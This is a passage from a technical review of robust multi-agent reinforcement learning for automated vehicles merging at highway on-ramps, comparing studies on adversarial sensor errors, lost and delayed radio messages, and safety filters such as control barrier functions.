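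But the fault-free figure comes from a different method. Measuring how much harm the errors still do requires testing OFT-MARL both with and without them, and Shi and colleagues report the test without errors only for the best seed. That seed's collision rate rose from 2.4% without errors to 6.8% with the adversary from its training, 10.1% with a new adversary and 10.4% with random errors. Shi and colleagues call the loss of performance against the new adversary marginal, although collisions were about four times as frequent as without errors.

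The fault-free fleet is also a low standard for safety, because it had a collision in one of every nine merges. Even the best OFT-MARL policy had a collision in about one of every 42 merges when all observations were correct. It is therefore unclear whether the method would still help a fleet that already crashes rarely.

The best policy had more collisions under random errors than under the larger errors produced by its training adversary. One likely reason is that large errors are easier to detect. Random errors vary in size, and the GRU's training included few of the smaller ones.

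### Accuracy of detection and correction

Over 1,000 episodes with the adversary, the GRU detected 9,296 of 9,708 false observations, a recall of 95.8%. It raised 37 false alarms among 59,748 correct observations, so its precision, the share of alarms that were justified, was 99.6%. It missed 412 false observations, an average of about two for every five merges, though some of these may have been harmless.

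The precision is high partly because false observations were common in the test, making up 14% of the total. Suppose only one observation in 10,000 were false and the GRU made mistakes at the same rates. In a million observations, it would detect 96 of the 100 false ones and raise about 620 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. A false alarm does limited damage if the estimate that comes with it is accurate, because the policy replaces correct data with something close to it.

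Correction was less complete than detection. The GRU reduced the average position error from 9.10 m to 3.36 m and the average speed error from 3.46 m/s to 1.45 m/s. In the earlier follower-and-leader example, average errors made a true time-to-collision of 4 s appear to be about 19 s. The average errors left after correction would still make it appear to be 6.6 s, which could delay braking. Shi and colleagues did not compare the GRU with a conventional tracking filter, which predicts a neighbour's next position from its previous position and speed. Such a filter might achieve much of the same correction without learning.

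Shi and colleagues give two examples of how the GRU handles errors, one with a sudden jump and one with a gradual drift. In both, vehicle 2 receives false data about vehicle 3 from step 4 onwards. Without detection, vehicle 2 would probably brake needlessly because vehicle 3 appears to be pushing ahead. The GRU detects the 6.0 m jump immediately and estimates a position for vehicle 3 only 0.8 m ahead of the true one.

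It does not identify the drift until step 7, when the observed position is wrong by 4.0 m and the speed by 1.60 m/s. The estimates reduce these errors to 1.4 m and 0.36 m/s, and vehicle 2 correctly keeps its speed and passes first. The three-step delay did no harm here, but in the earlier crash caused by a random error, the collision came only two steps after the false position.

The GRU detected the drift because vehicle 3 seemed to keep accelerating, which did not fit the normal driving pattern it had learned from vehicles that all shared one policy. A human driver might really accelerate like that, and the GRU could then classify correct data as false and give the policy an estimate that places the car too far back. Shi and colleagues suggest adding information about driving habits to cope with more varied vehicles, but they did not test any human-driven ones.

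### Raising the noise gradually

Lin and colleagues' method, CA-MAPPO, adds adversarial samples to MAPPO's training and gradually increases the noise. The usual reason for such a curriculum is that a vehicle given heavily corrupted data from the start crashes whatever it does, so it learns little about which actions are good. If the errors start small, it can learn the basic manoeuvre first and adapt it later.

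In the tests with human-driven vehicles, CA-MAPPO succeeded in over 70% of merges and reached average speeds of up to just over 19 m/s (68 km/h). It outperformed both MAPPO and MAACKTR, another multi-agent actor-critic method. The speed is the highest average in any of the tests, so it does not show how much noise slows the traffic. A success rate just above 70% would also mean that nearly three in ten merges failed.

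CA-MAPPO makes training harder by raising the noise intensity over time. OFT-MARL instead trains the fleet against an adversary that starts untrained and improves along with it, so the vehicles probably meet easier errors first there too. The results do not show which approach works better, because the two studies use different roads, traffic and measures of success.

### Adversarial training of a single vehicle

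Work on single vehicles began earlier. *Towards Robust On-Ramp Merging via Augmented Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a merging vehicle that learns from V2X messages and surveillance camera images. During training, the method scales the messages by random factors and blurs the images. Its advantage over other methods was larger when the messages or images were noisy.

Random changes like these rarely produce the most harmful error. *Robust Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Highway On-Ramps* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) therefore used two opponents. One is a learned adversary that disturbs the environment, for example by changing the grip of the road. The other uses the policy network's gradients to calculate the observation error that most changes the network's output. Training limits the resulting changes in the policy and in the critic's estimates. The method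 outperformed the methods it was compared with in mixed traffic at three densities. *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied a related approach to lane changes. According to Shi and colleagues, its search for harmful errors did not need access to the policy network.

In many of these methods, the adversary tries to minimise the vehicle's reward, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. Such an adversary may merely slow the vehicle down, as the one in the four-vehicle merge mostly did. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards the adversary only for collisions. The paper calls this a general-sum game because the two sides' rewards no longer cancel out.

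The vehicle turns left across oncoming traffic at a simulated intersection and controls only its acceleration. At each step, the adversary picks a target acceleration for the vehicle between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². A 50-iteration search then looks for the permitted observation error that brings the policy's output closest to this target. Since the adversary receives a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, it can learn to cause a crash through errors over several steps that each do little harm on their own.

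The vehicle trains against this adversary under two constraints:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\text{adv}}(o, \pi(o))\big] \le k_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\pi(o) - \pi(\hat o)\|^2 \le k_2 .$$

$Q^{\text{adv}}$, the adversary's critic, estimates how likely an action is to lead to a collision, because the adversary is rewarded only for collisions. The first constraint uses this critic to keep the vehicle's driving safe when observations are correct. The second keeps the acceleration chosen from a false observation close to the one chosen from the correct observation. During training, the weight of each constraint rises while the policy violates it. The constraints matter because a collision subtracts only 1 point from the vehicle's own reward, the same amount it gains in a single step at full speed.

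*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) limits the adversary to 5 of the 30 steps in an episode, and the adversary learns when to attack. False observations are therefore rare in the training data, so the algorithm keeps them in a separate store and draws half of each batch from it. Both studies compare their methods with an ordinary PPO policy. The table shows the collision rates. The error sizes refer to the network's inputs and are not in metres.

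| Largest error | PPO, in Fan and colleagues | Method of Fan and colleagues | PPO, in Wei and colleagues | Method of Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 58.7% | 4.0% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.03 | 96.5% | 25.5% | 82.2% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.0% | 12.8% | 87.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.07 | not tested | not tested | 90.0% | 38.7% |

Both methods prevent most of the collisions that PPO has at moderate error sizes. PPO had a perfect record on correct data in both studies, but this did not carry over to corrupted data. Corrupting 5 steps was enough to make it crash in over 80% of episodes, which supports the idea that a few critical moments decide most outcomes.

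Some of the smaller differences are less reliable. Fan and colleagues state that their method improves the success rate by at least 27.9% over earlier methods. This holds for the two larger error sizes, but at 0.01 their method succeeded slightly less often than an ordinary policy trained with soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm (96.0% against 99.2%). The method's collision rate also fell when the maximum error rose from 0.03 to 0.05, so the adversary may have failed to find errors that would have done more harm, as in the robot-hand tests.

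The two studies come from overlapping teams and use the same manoeuvre, but one reports that DARRL, an earlier defence, collided in 1.5% of episodes on correct data, while the other reports 18.3%. The spread between seeds in Wei and colleagues' results also looks too small. At the largest error size, their method's collision rate varies by only 0.29 percentage points between seeds, whereas chance alone would normally produce about 2 points with 500 independent test episodes per seed.

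### The cost on correct data

Training with errors can make a vehicle drive more cautiously than necessary when its data are correct. The slowdown was clearest with the method of Wei and colleagues, whose vehicle averaged 10.98 m/s on correct data, 15% slower than PPO at 12.97 m/s. Neither had any collisions, so the lower speed brought no measurable benefit in those episodes. In the study by Fan and colleagues, the slowdown was about 4% (12.57 against 13.05 m/s).

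A lower speed matters more at a merge than in a left turn by one vehicle. If every CAV in dense traffic drove 15% more slowly at the same spacing, the road would carry 15% fewer vehicles per hour. The single-vehicle results do not show whether a fleet with such a policy would queue.

As far as the results show, cooperative methods lost less performance on correct observations. The best OFT-MARL policy needed 17.67 steps on correct data, only 0.2 more than the best plain MADDPG policy trained with an adversary, and it collided far less often. At the T-junction, the full method of Wang and colleagues did no worse on correct images than their version that was not trained on altered images.

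The proportion of correct data in training seems to matter. Wei and colleagues also trained a version of their method with errors at every step, and it did clearly worse on correct data and against occasional errors. They attribute this to the lack of correct observations during training, which kept the vehicle from learning normal driving. In the test of OFT-MARL's detection, by contrast, 86% of observations were correct.

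The timing of the defence can matter even more. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), four agents navigate an 8-by-8 grid. An ordinary PPO policy succeeded in 95.8% of cases without observation errors but in only 2.5% under the worst of 21 attack settings. Adversarial training raised the worst result to 59.2%. A further training term, which rewards the policy for keeping the same action over a wider range of errors, raised it to 77.5%, and success without errors stayed at 95.0%.

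They also tried smoothing a policy after training. Smoothing adds random noise to the observation several times and combines the resulting actions, so that errors below a certain size can be proven not to change the outcome. One version had the largest proven size, 0.207, compared with 0.141 for the policy trained for this purpose, but its clean success fell below 60%. A grid has no speeds or braking distances, so the percentages do not apply to traffic, but a merging study could easily repeat the comparison.

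### Errors unlike those in training

Training a new adversary against the finished policy is the best test of whether OFT-MARL's defence works against errors that were not used in training. When the policies had trained with random errors, a new adversary lowered the return by 5.6 points more than random errors did. For the best policy trained with an adversary, the difference was 1.0 point. Without the GRU, the figures were almost the same (5.1 and 1.0), so this protection seems to come from the training and not from detection. For plain MADDPG, training with an adversary made almost no difference (3.7 and 3.8). These figures are only roughly comparable because some are averages over six seeds and others are from the best seed.

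Wang and colleagues used the same type and strength of attack in training and testing, so their results do not show how well the defence generalises. During training, the vehicles always drove on correct images, and the algorithm used altered images only to calculate a penalty. The vehicles therefore never trained alongside one that was acting on altered images, though they coped well with such a vehicle in the tests.

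For random errors, Fan and colleagues measured how much the chosen acceleration changed but not how often the vehicle crashed. The change stayed below 0.15 for their method and sometimes exceeded 0.2 for DARRL. Such small changes are weak evidence of safety. In a related test with small errors, a policy trained with TD3, a relative of the algorithm behind MADDPG, was the steadiest of the unprotected policies, but it completed only 3.4% of its turns against the collision-seeking adversary at an error size of 0.03.

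Wei and colleagues trained their method with errors at no more than five steps, then tested it with errors at every step. It had 26.8% fewer collisions than the version trained on constant errors, but its success rate was 6.5% lower, probably because more of its episodes ended with the vehicle still waiting to turn. The method was much more sensitive to the size of the errors than to their number. Its collision rate hardly changed when the error size increased from 0.03 to 0.05, but rose from 4.4% to 38.7% between 0.05 and 0.07. A fleet owner who underestimated the largest sensor error by a third could therefore lose most of the method's protection.

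The merging experiments also leave out errors shared by many vehicles. OFT-MARL trains with errors in one vehicle's observation of one neighbour at a time, but a faulty roadside unit could mislead all four vehicles at every step. A constant bias would be especially hard for the GRU to detect because the observation history would contain no jump or drift.

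## Simulation experiments: lost, late and falsified messages

The experiments described so far changed values in a vehicle's observation. Radio messages can also be lost, arrive late or be forged. Researchers have tested merging with lost and late messages, but the most detailed results on forged messages come from a different kind of driving system.

### Five vehicles that lose messages

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for CAV Cooperative Merging Considering Communication Failure*, Fan and Chung (2025) trained five CAVs with MAPPO in the SUMO simulator, on a one-lane ramp that joins a two-lane road. The human-driven cars also broadcast their data. Each CAV measures its own motion with its own sensors. It receives the relative positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles by radio, and a roadside unit sends it the density, average speed and waiting times of its lane. The CAV can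 keep its speed, change it by 2 m/s or change lanes.

Every message gets lost with the same probability $p$, and the software replaces the missing values with zeros. The vehicle's observation becomes

$$o' = (e_0,\ \delta_1 e_1,\ \dots,\ \delta_6 e_6,\ \delta_7 l),$$

where $e_0$ describes the vehicle itself, $e_1$ to $e_6$ its neighbours and $l$ its lane. Each $\delta$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. If losses are independent, all seven messages arrive on only 21% of steps when $p$ is 0.2, and on 3% of steps when $p$ is 0.4.

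Training went best when no data was lost. A loss rate of 0.2 in the messages to the vehicles reduced speed and safety somewhat, and they fell much further when the critic also lost vehicle data at the same rate. A simulator can give the critic complete data, so this result matters mainly for training a fleet over real radio links. It also agrees with the four-vehicle merge of Shi and colleagues, where critics with true data led to fewer collisions.

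At a loss rate of 0.4, the collision rate hardly changed, but the vehicles drove more slowly and took longer to finish. Fan and Chung attribute this to the reward, which subtracts 200 points for a collision and 100 for running out of time. They also tested a version with attention, which computes a weight for each part of the observation, so the network can learn to give little weight to an entry full of zeros. Attention recovered some of the lost speed and time but made little difference to collisions.

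All these results are training curves, each recorded at a constant loss rate. They do not show what happens when a fleet trained on complete data starts to lose messages, as would happen with most published policies on the road.

### What a zero means

Fan and Chung's software also writes zeros when a vehicle has fewer than six neighbours, so a lost message looks the same as an empty slot. The zeros literally describe a car at the same position and speed as the vehicle itself, so the network has to learn from experience what they usually mean.

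What a policy learns to do when it receives a zero depends on the training conditions. In dense traffic there are nearly always six neighbours, so a zero almost always stands for a lost message, and the policy may learn to be careful. It would then be needlessly careful on a quiet road. Training without any message loss is more dangerous, because the policy has received zeros only where there was no vehicle and will treat a lost message about a car beside it as a free lane. The existence flag in Shi and colleagues' design does not help if the software also sets the flag to zero when a message is lost.

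Two remedies are to add a separate flag for missing data or to keep the last message and its time stamp. Suppose a ramp vehicle last received a message 0.3 s ago about a car 10 m behind it in the target lane. If their speeds differ by 3 m/s, the stored gap is wrong by about 1 m, a far smaller error than omitting the car from the observation.

*SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this second remedy at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. Half of the 90 vehicles were CAVs. Ten times a second, each CAV at the head of its lane chose to stop or go, and a rule-based layer cancelled any "go" that conflicted with another vehicle. Losing 10–50% of the messages about vehicle positions and speeds barely changed how many vehicles crossed or collided. The average crossing time rose by one to two times its normal standard deviation between episodes. Delaying the messages by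 30–180 ms had much the same effect.

Keeping old records works well here partly because they are not very old. If half of all messages are lost independently, the latest record is on average one step older than it would be without losses. At the target speed of 13.9 m/s, a car moves 1.4 m in one step. Five losses in a row, which would put the recorded position off by about 7 m, happen about 3% of the time. A small increase in collisions could also have gone unnoticed, since the collision rate in the main test was 0.10%, or about four of the 4,050 vehicles.

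The CAVs also send each other messages about whether they intend to stop or go. Losing up to half of these messages made little difference, but with no messages at all, the collision rate rose from 0.10% to 1.22% and the share of vehicles that crossed fell from 97.5% to 90.8%.

Old data are less useful when neighbours behave unpredictably. In one test, most human drivers were aggressive, and every 12–22 s one of them made an abrupt manoeuvre, such as braking hard or forcing a lane change. The collision rate was 8.42%, compared with 0.10% in ordinary heavy traffic with the same communication settings.

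In platooning, where vehicles follow one another at short distances, engineers have used several other responses to lost messages. In *DCT-MARL*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025) list repeating the last control command, interpolating from past data and falling back on adaptive cruise control, and note that these methods often fail to guarantee safety when losses are heavy. In their method, each vehicle learns which neighbours' messages to use, depending on the traffic and on which links are working. They also found that the vast majority of MARL studies of platoons assume perfect communication.

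### Why late data call for a record of past actions

Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Late data break this assumption even if they are complete and accurate.

Suppose a ramp vehicle receives a report that, 2 s ago, the car ahead was 15 m away and driving at the same speed. That car has not changed its speed since. If the ramp vehicle has also kept its speed, the gap is still 15 m. If it has accelerated at 2 m/s² since then, the gap is now 11 m, and if it has braked at the same rate, 19 m. The report is the same in all three cases, so a policy that receives only the report cannot tell them apart.

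The vehicle does know what it has done in the meantime. In the random-delay Markov decision process, the policy's input is therefore

$$x_t = (o_t,\ u_t,\ \omega_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the newest observation that has arrived, $\omega_t$ is its age in steps, and $u_t$ is a list of the vehicle's recent actions. The age indicates which of these actions the observation does not yet reflect. Together, the three give the policy enough information to estimate the present situation, as long as the delay never exceeds the length of the list and the other drivers' behaviour depends only on the traffic.

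*Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging under Stochastic Communication Latency* (Tabrizian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this model to merging and gives an eight-step example. The table shows steps 3 to 8, using the delays from that example.

| Step | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of the measurement made at this step | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
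| Step at which it arrives | 3 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Newest measurement available | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Its age ($\omega_t$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Actions taken since | none | 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | none |

At step 6, the vehicle still works with the traffic as it was at step 3, plus its own actions at steps 3, 4 and 5. At step 8 three measurements arrive together, and it keeps the newest. The measurements from steps 4 and 5 arrive at step 9, when the vehicle already has newer data, so they are as good as lost. (The paper's version of the table has measurement 4 in use at step 7, two steps before it arrives.)

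### One vehicle with delays of up to two seconds

Tabrizian and colleagues built a method called DAROM on this model. The 2026 version of their paper tests it on a single learning vehicle, which knows its own position and speed immediately. The vehicle has no sensors for observing other traffic and receives no messages from other vehicles, so all its information about them comes from a roadside unit, with a random delay of up to 2.0 s. Such units typically deliver data within about 0.1 s, but the researchers chose the longer limit as a stress test.

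A gated recurrent unit, the type of network that Shi and colleagues used to detect false observations, summarises the vehicle's past actions. Other layers combine this summary with the late observation and its age, and the policy uses the result to choose an acceleration and a lane change. A separate safety controller overrides the action if the gap is too short for the vehicle to stop.

The simulated traffic volumes come from recordings of US Highway 101. In dense traffic, each of the five lanes carried about 1,400 vehicles per hour. The results there, from 500 test episodes repeated with three random seeds, were:

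| Method | Merged | Collided | Did not merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAROM | 99.80% | 0.00% | 0.20% |
| DAROM without the safety controller | 97.60% | 2.40% | 0.00% |
| Same input, but no separate layers to process it | 97.41% | 0.13% | 2.46% |
| Constant-velocity prediction | 94.94% | 4.79% | 0.00% |
| Earlier learned method that ignores the delay | 90.09% | 9.78% | 0.13% |
| Conventional planner | 83.10% | 16.70% | 0.20% |
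| Late observation only | 41.25% | 56.75% | 2.00% |
| Late observation and its age | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Late observation and past actions | 0% | 100% | 0% |

DAROM had no collisions in 1,500 episodes, so its true collision rate in this traffic is probably below 0.2%. Because the paper reports no test without delay, the results do not show how much harm the delays do. For example, Tabrizian and colleagues blame the conventional planner's collisions on the random delays, but it also collided in 16.3% of episodes in light traffic, and the cause may simply be a poor planner.

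The last two rows are surprising because these policies had more information than the one that received only the late observation. Extra information cannot make the best possible policy worse, since a policy can always ignore it, so these two policies must have failed to learn. Their training curves do not converge. Tabrizian and colleagues conclude that the vehicle needs both the observation's age and the past actions. This is right in theory, but two failed training runs are weak evidence for it.

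The constant-velocity predictor is a better comparison. It moves each neighbour forward by its relative speed multiplied by the age of the data, so it places a car that was 15 m ahead and 2 m/s slower 0.8 s ago 13.4 m ahead now. With this correction, which needs no record of past actions, a policy merged in 95% of episodes, but its 4.79% collision rate is still far too high for a real vehicle. The prediction is wrong whenever either vehicle has braked or accelerated since the measurement.

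The separate layers in DAROM mainly reduced the number of vehicles that never merged. The paper's text gives a 2.46% collision rate for the version without these layers, but the results table lists 2.46% as the share of vehicles that never merged and only 0.13% as the share that collided.

DAROM's safety in medium and light traffic comes mostly from its safety controller. Adding the controller cut the share of episodes with a collision from 14.84% to 0.00% in medium traffic and from 8.18% to 0.40% in light traffic. The results for dense traffic understate its importance, because the vehicle collided in only 2.40% of episodes there without it. The controller's formula uses the current gap, which a vehicle with late data would have to estimate.

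Tabrizian and colleagues trained the policy on evenly distributed delays and also tested it with four other delay patterns. In one, the network switched between normal operation and congestion, with each period of congestion lasting 1 s on average. The vehicle merged in every episode under all four patterns. None of the patterns included delays above 2.0 s, so these tests do not show what happens when a delay exceeds the limit used in training.

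A maximum delay of 2.0 s may also be a milder test than it seems. If each measurement has its own delay and the vehicle always uses the newest measurement it has received, as in the timeline, its data are on average only 0.44 s old, and more than 1 s old on just 2% of steps. However, the paper's description of the delay patterns suggests that the age of the data itself may have been random, in which case the average would be 1.0 s. The surrounding traffic was also slow, with top speeds of 8–13 m/s. A car moves 26 m in 2 s at 13 m/s, compared with 60 m at 30 m/s.

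### Loss compared with delay

An earlier study, *Novel Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robust Decision Making of CAV under Delays* (Kherroubi, 2024), combined delayed and lost messages, again with a single learning vehicle. It simulated a ramp on Interstate 80 in California, where the traffic drove at 22–34 m/s, and ran 10,000 test episodes for each of the 25 combinations of five average delays (10–90 ms) and five loss rates (0.1–0.9).

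His "blind actor-critic" changes how the critic learns and does not try to reconstruct the missing observations. An ordinary critic treats two successive messages as one step apart, whether 0.1 s or 1 s has passed between them. Kherroubi's critic divides the waiting time into $n$ steps of fixed length and aims for

$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} \hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n V(s'),$$

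where $s'$ is the next state received and $V(s')$ is the estimated return from it. The rewards $\hat r$ for the steps in between are estimates, for example on a straight line between the last known reward and the next one. If the steps are 0.1 s long and the next message takes 0.5 s, the critic adds five estimated rewards and discounts the value of the new state five times.

| Method | Collisions | Emergency braking |
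|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actor-critic, trained on regular data | 15 | 23 |
| Ordinary actor-critic, trained with loss and delay | 7 | 7 |
| The same, with a motion model to fill in missing states | 15 | 27 |
| Blind actor-critic | 0 | 0 |

Collisions were rare with all four methods. Even if all 15 collisions had happened under one combination of loss and delay, the collision rate for that combination would be 0.15%. The difference between 7 collisions and 0 is unlikely to be due to chance if both methods ran the same number of episodes, but a difference like that between 15 and 7 would occur by chance about one time in seven. The traffic was also fairly light, with one car every 3.25 s on the main lane.

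Kherroubi found that the results depended more on the loss rate, especially from 0.5 upwards, than on the average delay. The ranges he chose probably explain much of this. At 30 m/s, a car moves 2.7 m during a delay of 90 ms. If vehicles send a message every 0.1 s and 90% are lost, one arrives every 1 s on average, and the car moves 30 m in that time. Longer delays, like those in the DAROM tests, might well have mattered as much as loss.

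Messages can also be far apart in time when the radio link works perfectly. Under European rules that Kherroubi describes, stations that report detected objects send each message between 0.1 s and 1 s after the previous one. They send it before the full second has passed if, for example, an object has moved more than 4 m or its speed has changed by more than 0.5 m/s. These rules reduce the load on the radio channel, so a gap between messages does not necessarily indicate a fault.

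### Delay in a cooperating fleet

DAROM and the blind actor-critic each control one vehicle, and the traffic around it does not depend on radio data. In a fleet, every vehicle acts on late data about the others, which can make their decisions incompatible.

In the earlier example, vehicle A is 40 m from the merging point, vehicle B is 44 m from it on the other road, and the closer one goes first. If both drive at 20 m/s and receive each other's position 0.5 s late, each places the other 10 m too far back. A calculates that B is 54 m from the merging point, and B calculates that A is 50 m from it, so both go. At this speed, any uncorrected delay above 0.2 s makes both vehicles go. The delay causes a conflict even though it affects both vehicles in the same way, whereas an error in one vehicle's position that everyone receives does not. If each vehicle corrected for the delay by placing the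 other 10 m further forward, B would yield.

The random-delay model is also less complete for a fleet, because each vehicle has a record of its own recent actions but not of its neighbours' actions, which were also based on late data. *Rainbow Delay Compensation* (2025), a general method for multi-agent tasks, gives every observed object its own delay and trains a second network to reconstruct the delay-free observation. One version of this network does so in a single calculation, and the other predicts one step at a time up to the present. Xu and colleagues add past actions and the delay to the input of each vehicle in a platoon, much as DAROM does for one vehicle.

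In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) trained a fleet for highway driving with delayed messages in the simulator CARLA. The vehicles kept or changed lanes but did not merge from a ramp. With a fixed delay of two steps, the fleet, which also used a safety filter, had 2 collisions in 50 test episodes. An earlier method with a safety filter but no delays in training had 15, and a version with delays in training but no filter had 42. The filter therefore seems to have prevented more collisions than training with delays did.

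With random delays of zero to five steps, the full method had no collisions. With fixed delays of one, two and five steps, it had 0, 2 and 1 collisions respectively. There is no sign that longer delays did more harm, but 50 episodes are too few to tell such small differences from chance.

### False messages between language models

*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of lost, late and falsified messages in 32 dangerous situations in CARLA. A large language model, not a MARL policy, drives each of the four CAVs. The vehicles exchange their positions and speeds, along with descriptions of the traffic and their intentions in ordinary language. The results show how false messages can affect cooperation, but the numbers do not apply to learned merging policies.

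The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations.

| Messages | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55.9 | 72% | 0.51 |
| None, vehicles drive independently | 34.7 | 56% | 1.04 |
| Lost | 39.6 | 58% | 1.49 |
| Delayed or replayed | 42.3 | 58% | 0.58 |
| Falsified | 30.3 | 43% | 0.55 |
| Falsified, with defence | 51.3 | 63% | 0.49 |

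Falsified messages led to a lower driving score than no messages at all, but they hardly changed the number of collisions between vehicles. They mostly kept the vehicles from completing their routes, much as the adversary in the four-vehicle merge mostly caused delay. Lost messages had a smaller effect on the driving score but nearly tripled the number of collisions.

The defence uses language models to look for malicious content, compare each message with what the vehicle's own cameras show, and check it against other vehicles' messages and earlier ones. It recovered most of the driving score lost to falsified messages. Delayed and replayed messages were harder to detect because their content had once been true, and the defence raised the driving score only from 42.3 to 46.3.

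The checks took between 0.7 and 3.1 s, depending on the language model. Gao and colleagues put the limit for real-time use at 20–500 ms. The simulator paused until the models had finished, but a car moving at 25 m/s would travel at least 17 m before the result was available.

### Merging methods designed for communication failure

Vehicles can also deal with unreliable messages without a learned policy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fault-tolerant cooperative driving at highway on-ramps considering communication failure*, developed such a decision model, which adjusts the cooperative plan whenever the state of communication changes. According to Fan and Chung's summary, the study found that when a merging vehicle loses its connection, the vehicles next to it may face a collision and those further back may be delayed, while vehicles further ahead are unaffected. A fleet could use this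 distinction to replan only for the vehicles at risk.

Some conventional methods also come with guarantees. Fan, Wang and Liu (2023), in *A Reliable Wireless Protocol for Highway and Metered-Ramp CAV*, proved that their merging protocol maintains a safe time headway no matter how many messages are lost. Such a proof is possible only if every vehicle has a safe action to take when an expected message doesn't arrive. In simulations, the protocol's merging success rate matched or exceeded the alternatives' in all 18 comparisons. For late messages, *A constrained optimal control framework for vehicle platoons with delayed communication* (2023) describes a method that plans the merging of whole platoons so that they avoid collisions as long as the delay stays below a known limit.

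None of the learned merging policies tested with lost or late messages has a comparable proof. Fan and Chung compared their method only with MAPPO, and neither Kherroubi nor Tabrizian and colleagues included a conventional method designed for communication failure. It is therefore unknown whether learning handles unreliable messages better than rules written to handle them.

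## Safety filters that allow for observation error

A safety filter checks every action a policy proposes and replaces any that looks unsafe. It requires a model of how vehicles move, but not of how the policy works. In the experiments with late messages, a filter prevented most of DAROM's collisions. However, a filter also relies on observations, so a false position can cause errors in the filter just as it does in the policy.

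### A stopping-distance check

The simplest filter compares the gap to the vehicle ahead with the distance needed to stop closing in on it. If the closing speed is $\Delta v$, the strongest braking is $b$ and the gap must never fall below $g_{\min}$, the vehicle needs a gap of at least

$$g_{\min} + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2b}.$$

A vehicle that closes at 6 m/s, can brake at 4 m/s² and must keep a minimum gap of 5 m needs a gap of at least 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 m when it starts braking. The filter does not change the policy's actions until the gap shrinks to 9.5 m, when it applies the brakes.

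Now suppose the observed gap may be up to 3 m too long and the observed closing speed up to 1 m/s too low. The vehicle may really be closing at 7 m/s, which takes 6.1 m of braking, so the filter has to brake at an observed gap of 5 + 6.1 + 3 = 14.1 m. Without these margins, it would not brake until the observed gap was 9.5 m. The true gap could then be 6.5 m, and the vehicle would stop closing only 0.4 m from the car ahead.

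The gap at which a filter must brake grows quickly with the errors it allows for. A filter that allowed for the adversary's average errors in the four-vehicle merge (9.10 m and 3.46 m/s) would have to brake at an observed gap of 25.3 m.

The check also assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) instead allows for a leader that brakes as hard as it can. Suppose a vehicle at 25 m/s follows one at 19 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The gap shrinks by 4.5 m if the leader keeps its speed, but by 33 m if both vehicles brake at that rate to a standstill.

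### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions turn this kind of check into a condition on every action. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the traffic state $x$ that is negative when the state is unsafe and zero or positive otherwise. The states with $h(x) \ge 0$ form the safe set. In the simplest version, an action $u$ is acceptable if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The safety margin $h$ may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when little is left, and not at all once it reaches zero. A vehicle that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition therefore never leaves it. If the policy's action fails the condition, the filter applies the closest action that meets it.

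For example, *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2024) requires a fixed minimum distance plus a distance that grows with the vehicle's own speed. With a minimum of 5 m and 1 s of headway, a vehicle driving at 25 m/s, 40 m behind a car at 19 m/s, has a margin of 40 − 5 − 25 = 10 m. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 0.5 × 10 = 5 m/s. The vehicle is closing at 6 m/s, so it has to brake at 1 m/s² or more to shorten the required distance by at least 1 m every second.

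A vehicle with imperfect data doesn't know $x$. It has only an observation $\hat x$ and a set $X(\hat x)$ of true states that could lie behind it. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give a robust form of the condition, which one action must satisfy for all of these states:

$$\min_{x \in X(\hat x)} \big[\dot h(x,u) + \alpha\, h(x)\big] \ge 0.$$

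With the 3 m and 1 m/s errors from the stopping-distance check, the true margin may be only 7 m and the true closing speed 7 m/s. The filter then requires braking at 3.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s².

The worst true state is easy to find in this example but not in general, so Dean and colleagues subtract an allowance that grows with the error bound and the strength of the action. Ahmad and colleagues found an exact formula for their distance rule. If the positions and speeds of both vehicles can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the margin falls by $\epsilon(2+\varphi)$, where $\varphi$ is the headway in seconds. With their headway of 1.8 s, errors of 1 m and 1 m/s reduce the margin by 3.8 m. But larger allowances are not always better. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) warns that very large robustness settings make the control fluctuate drastically in response to tiny changes in the state.

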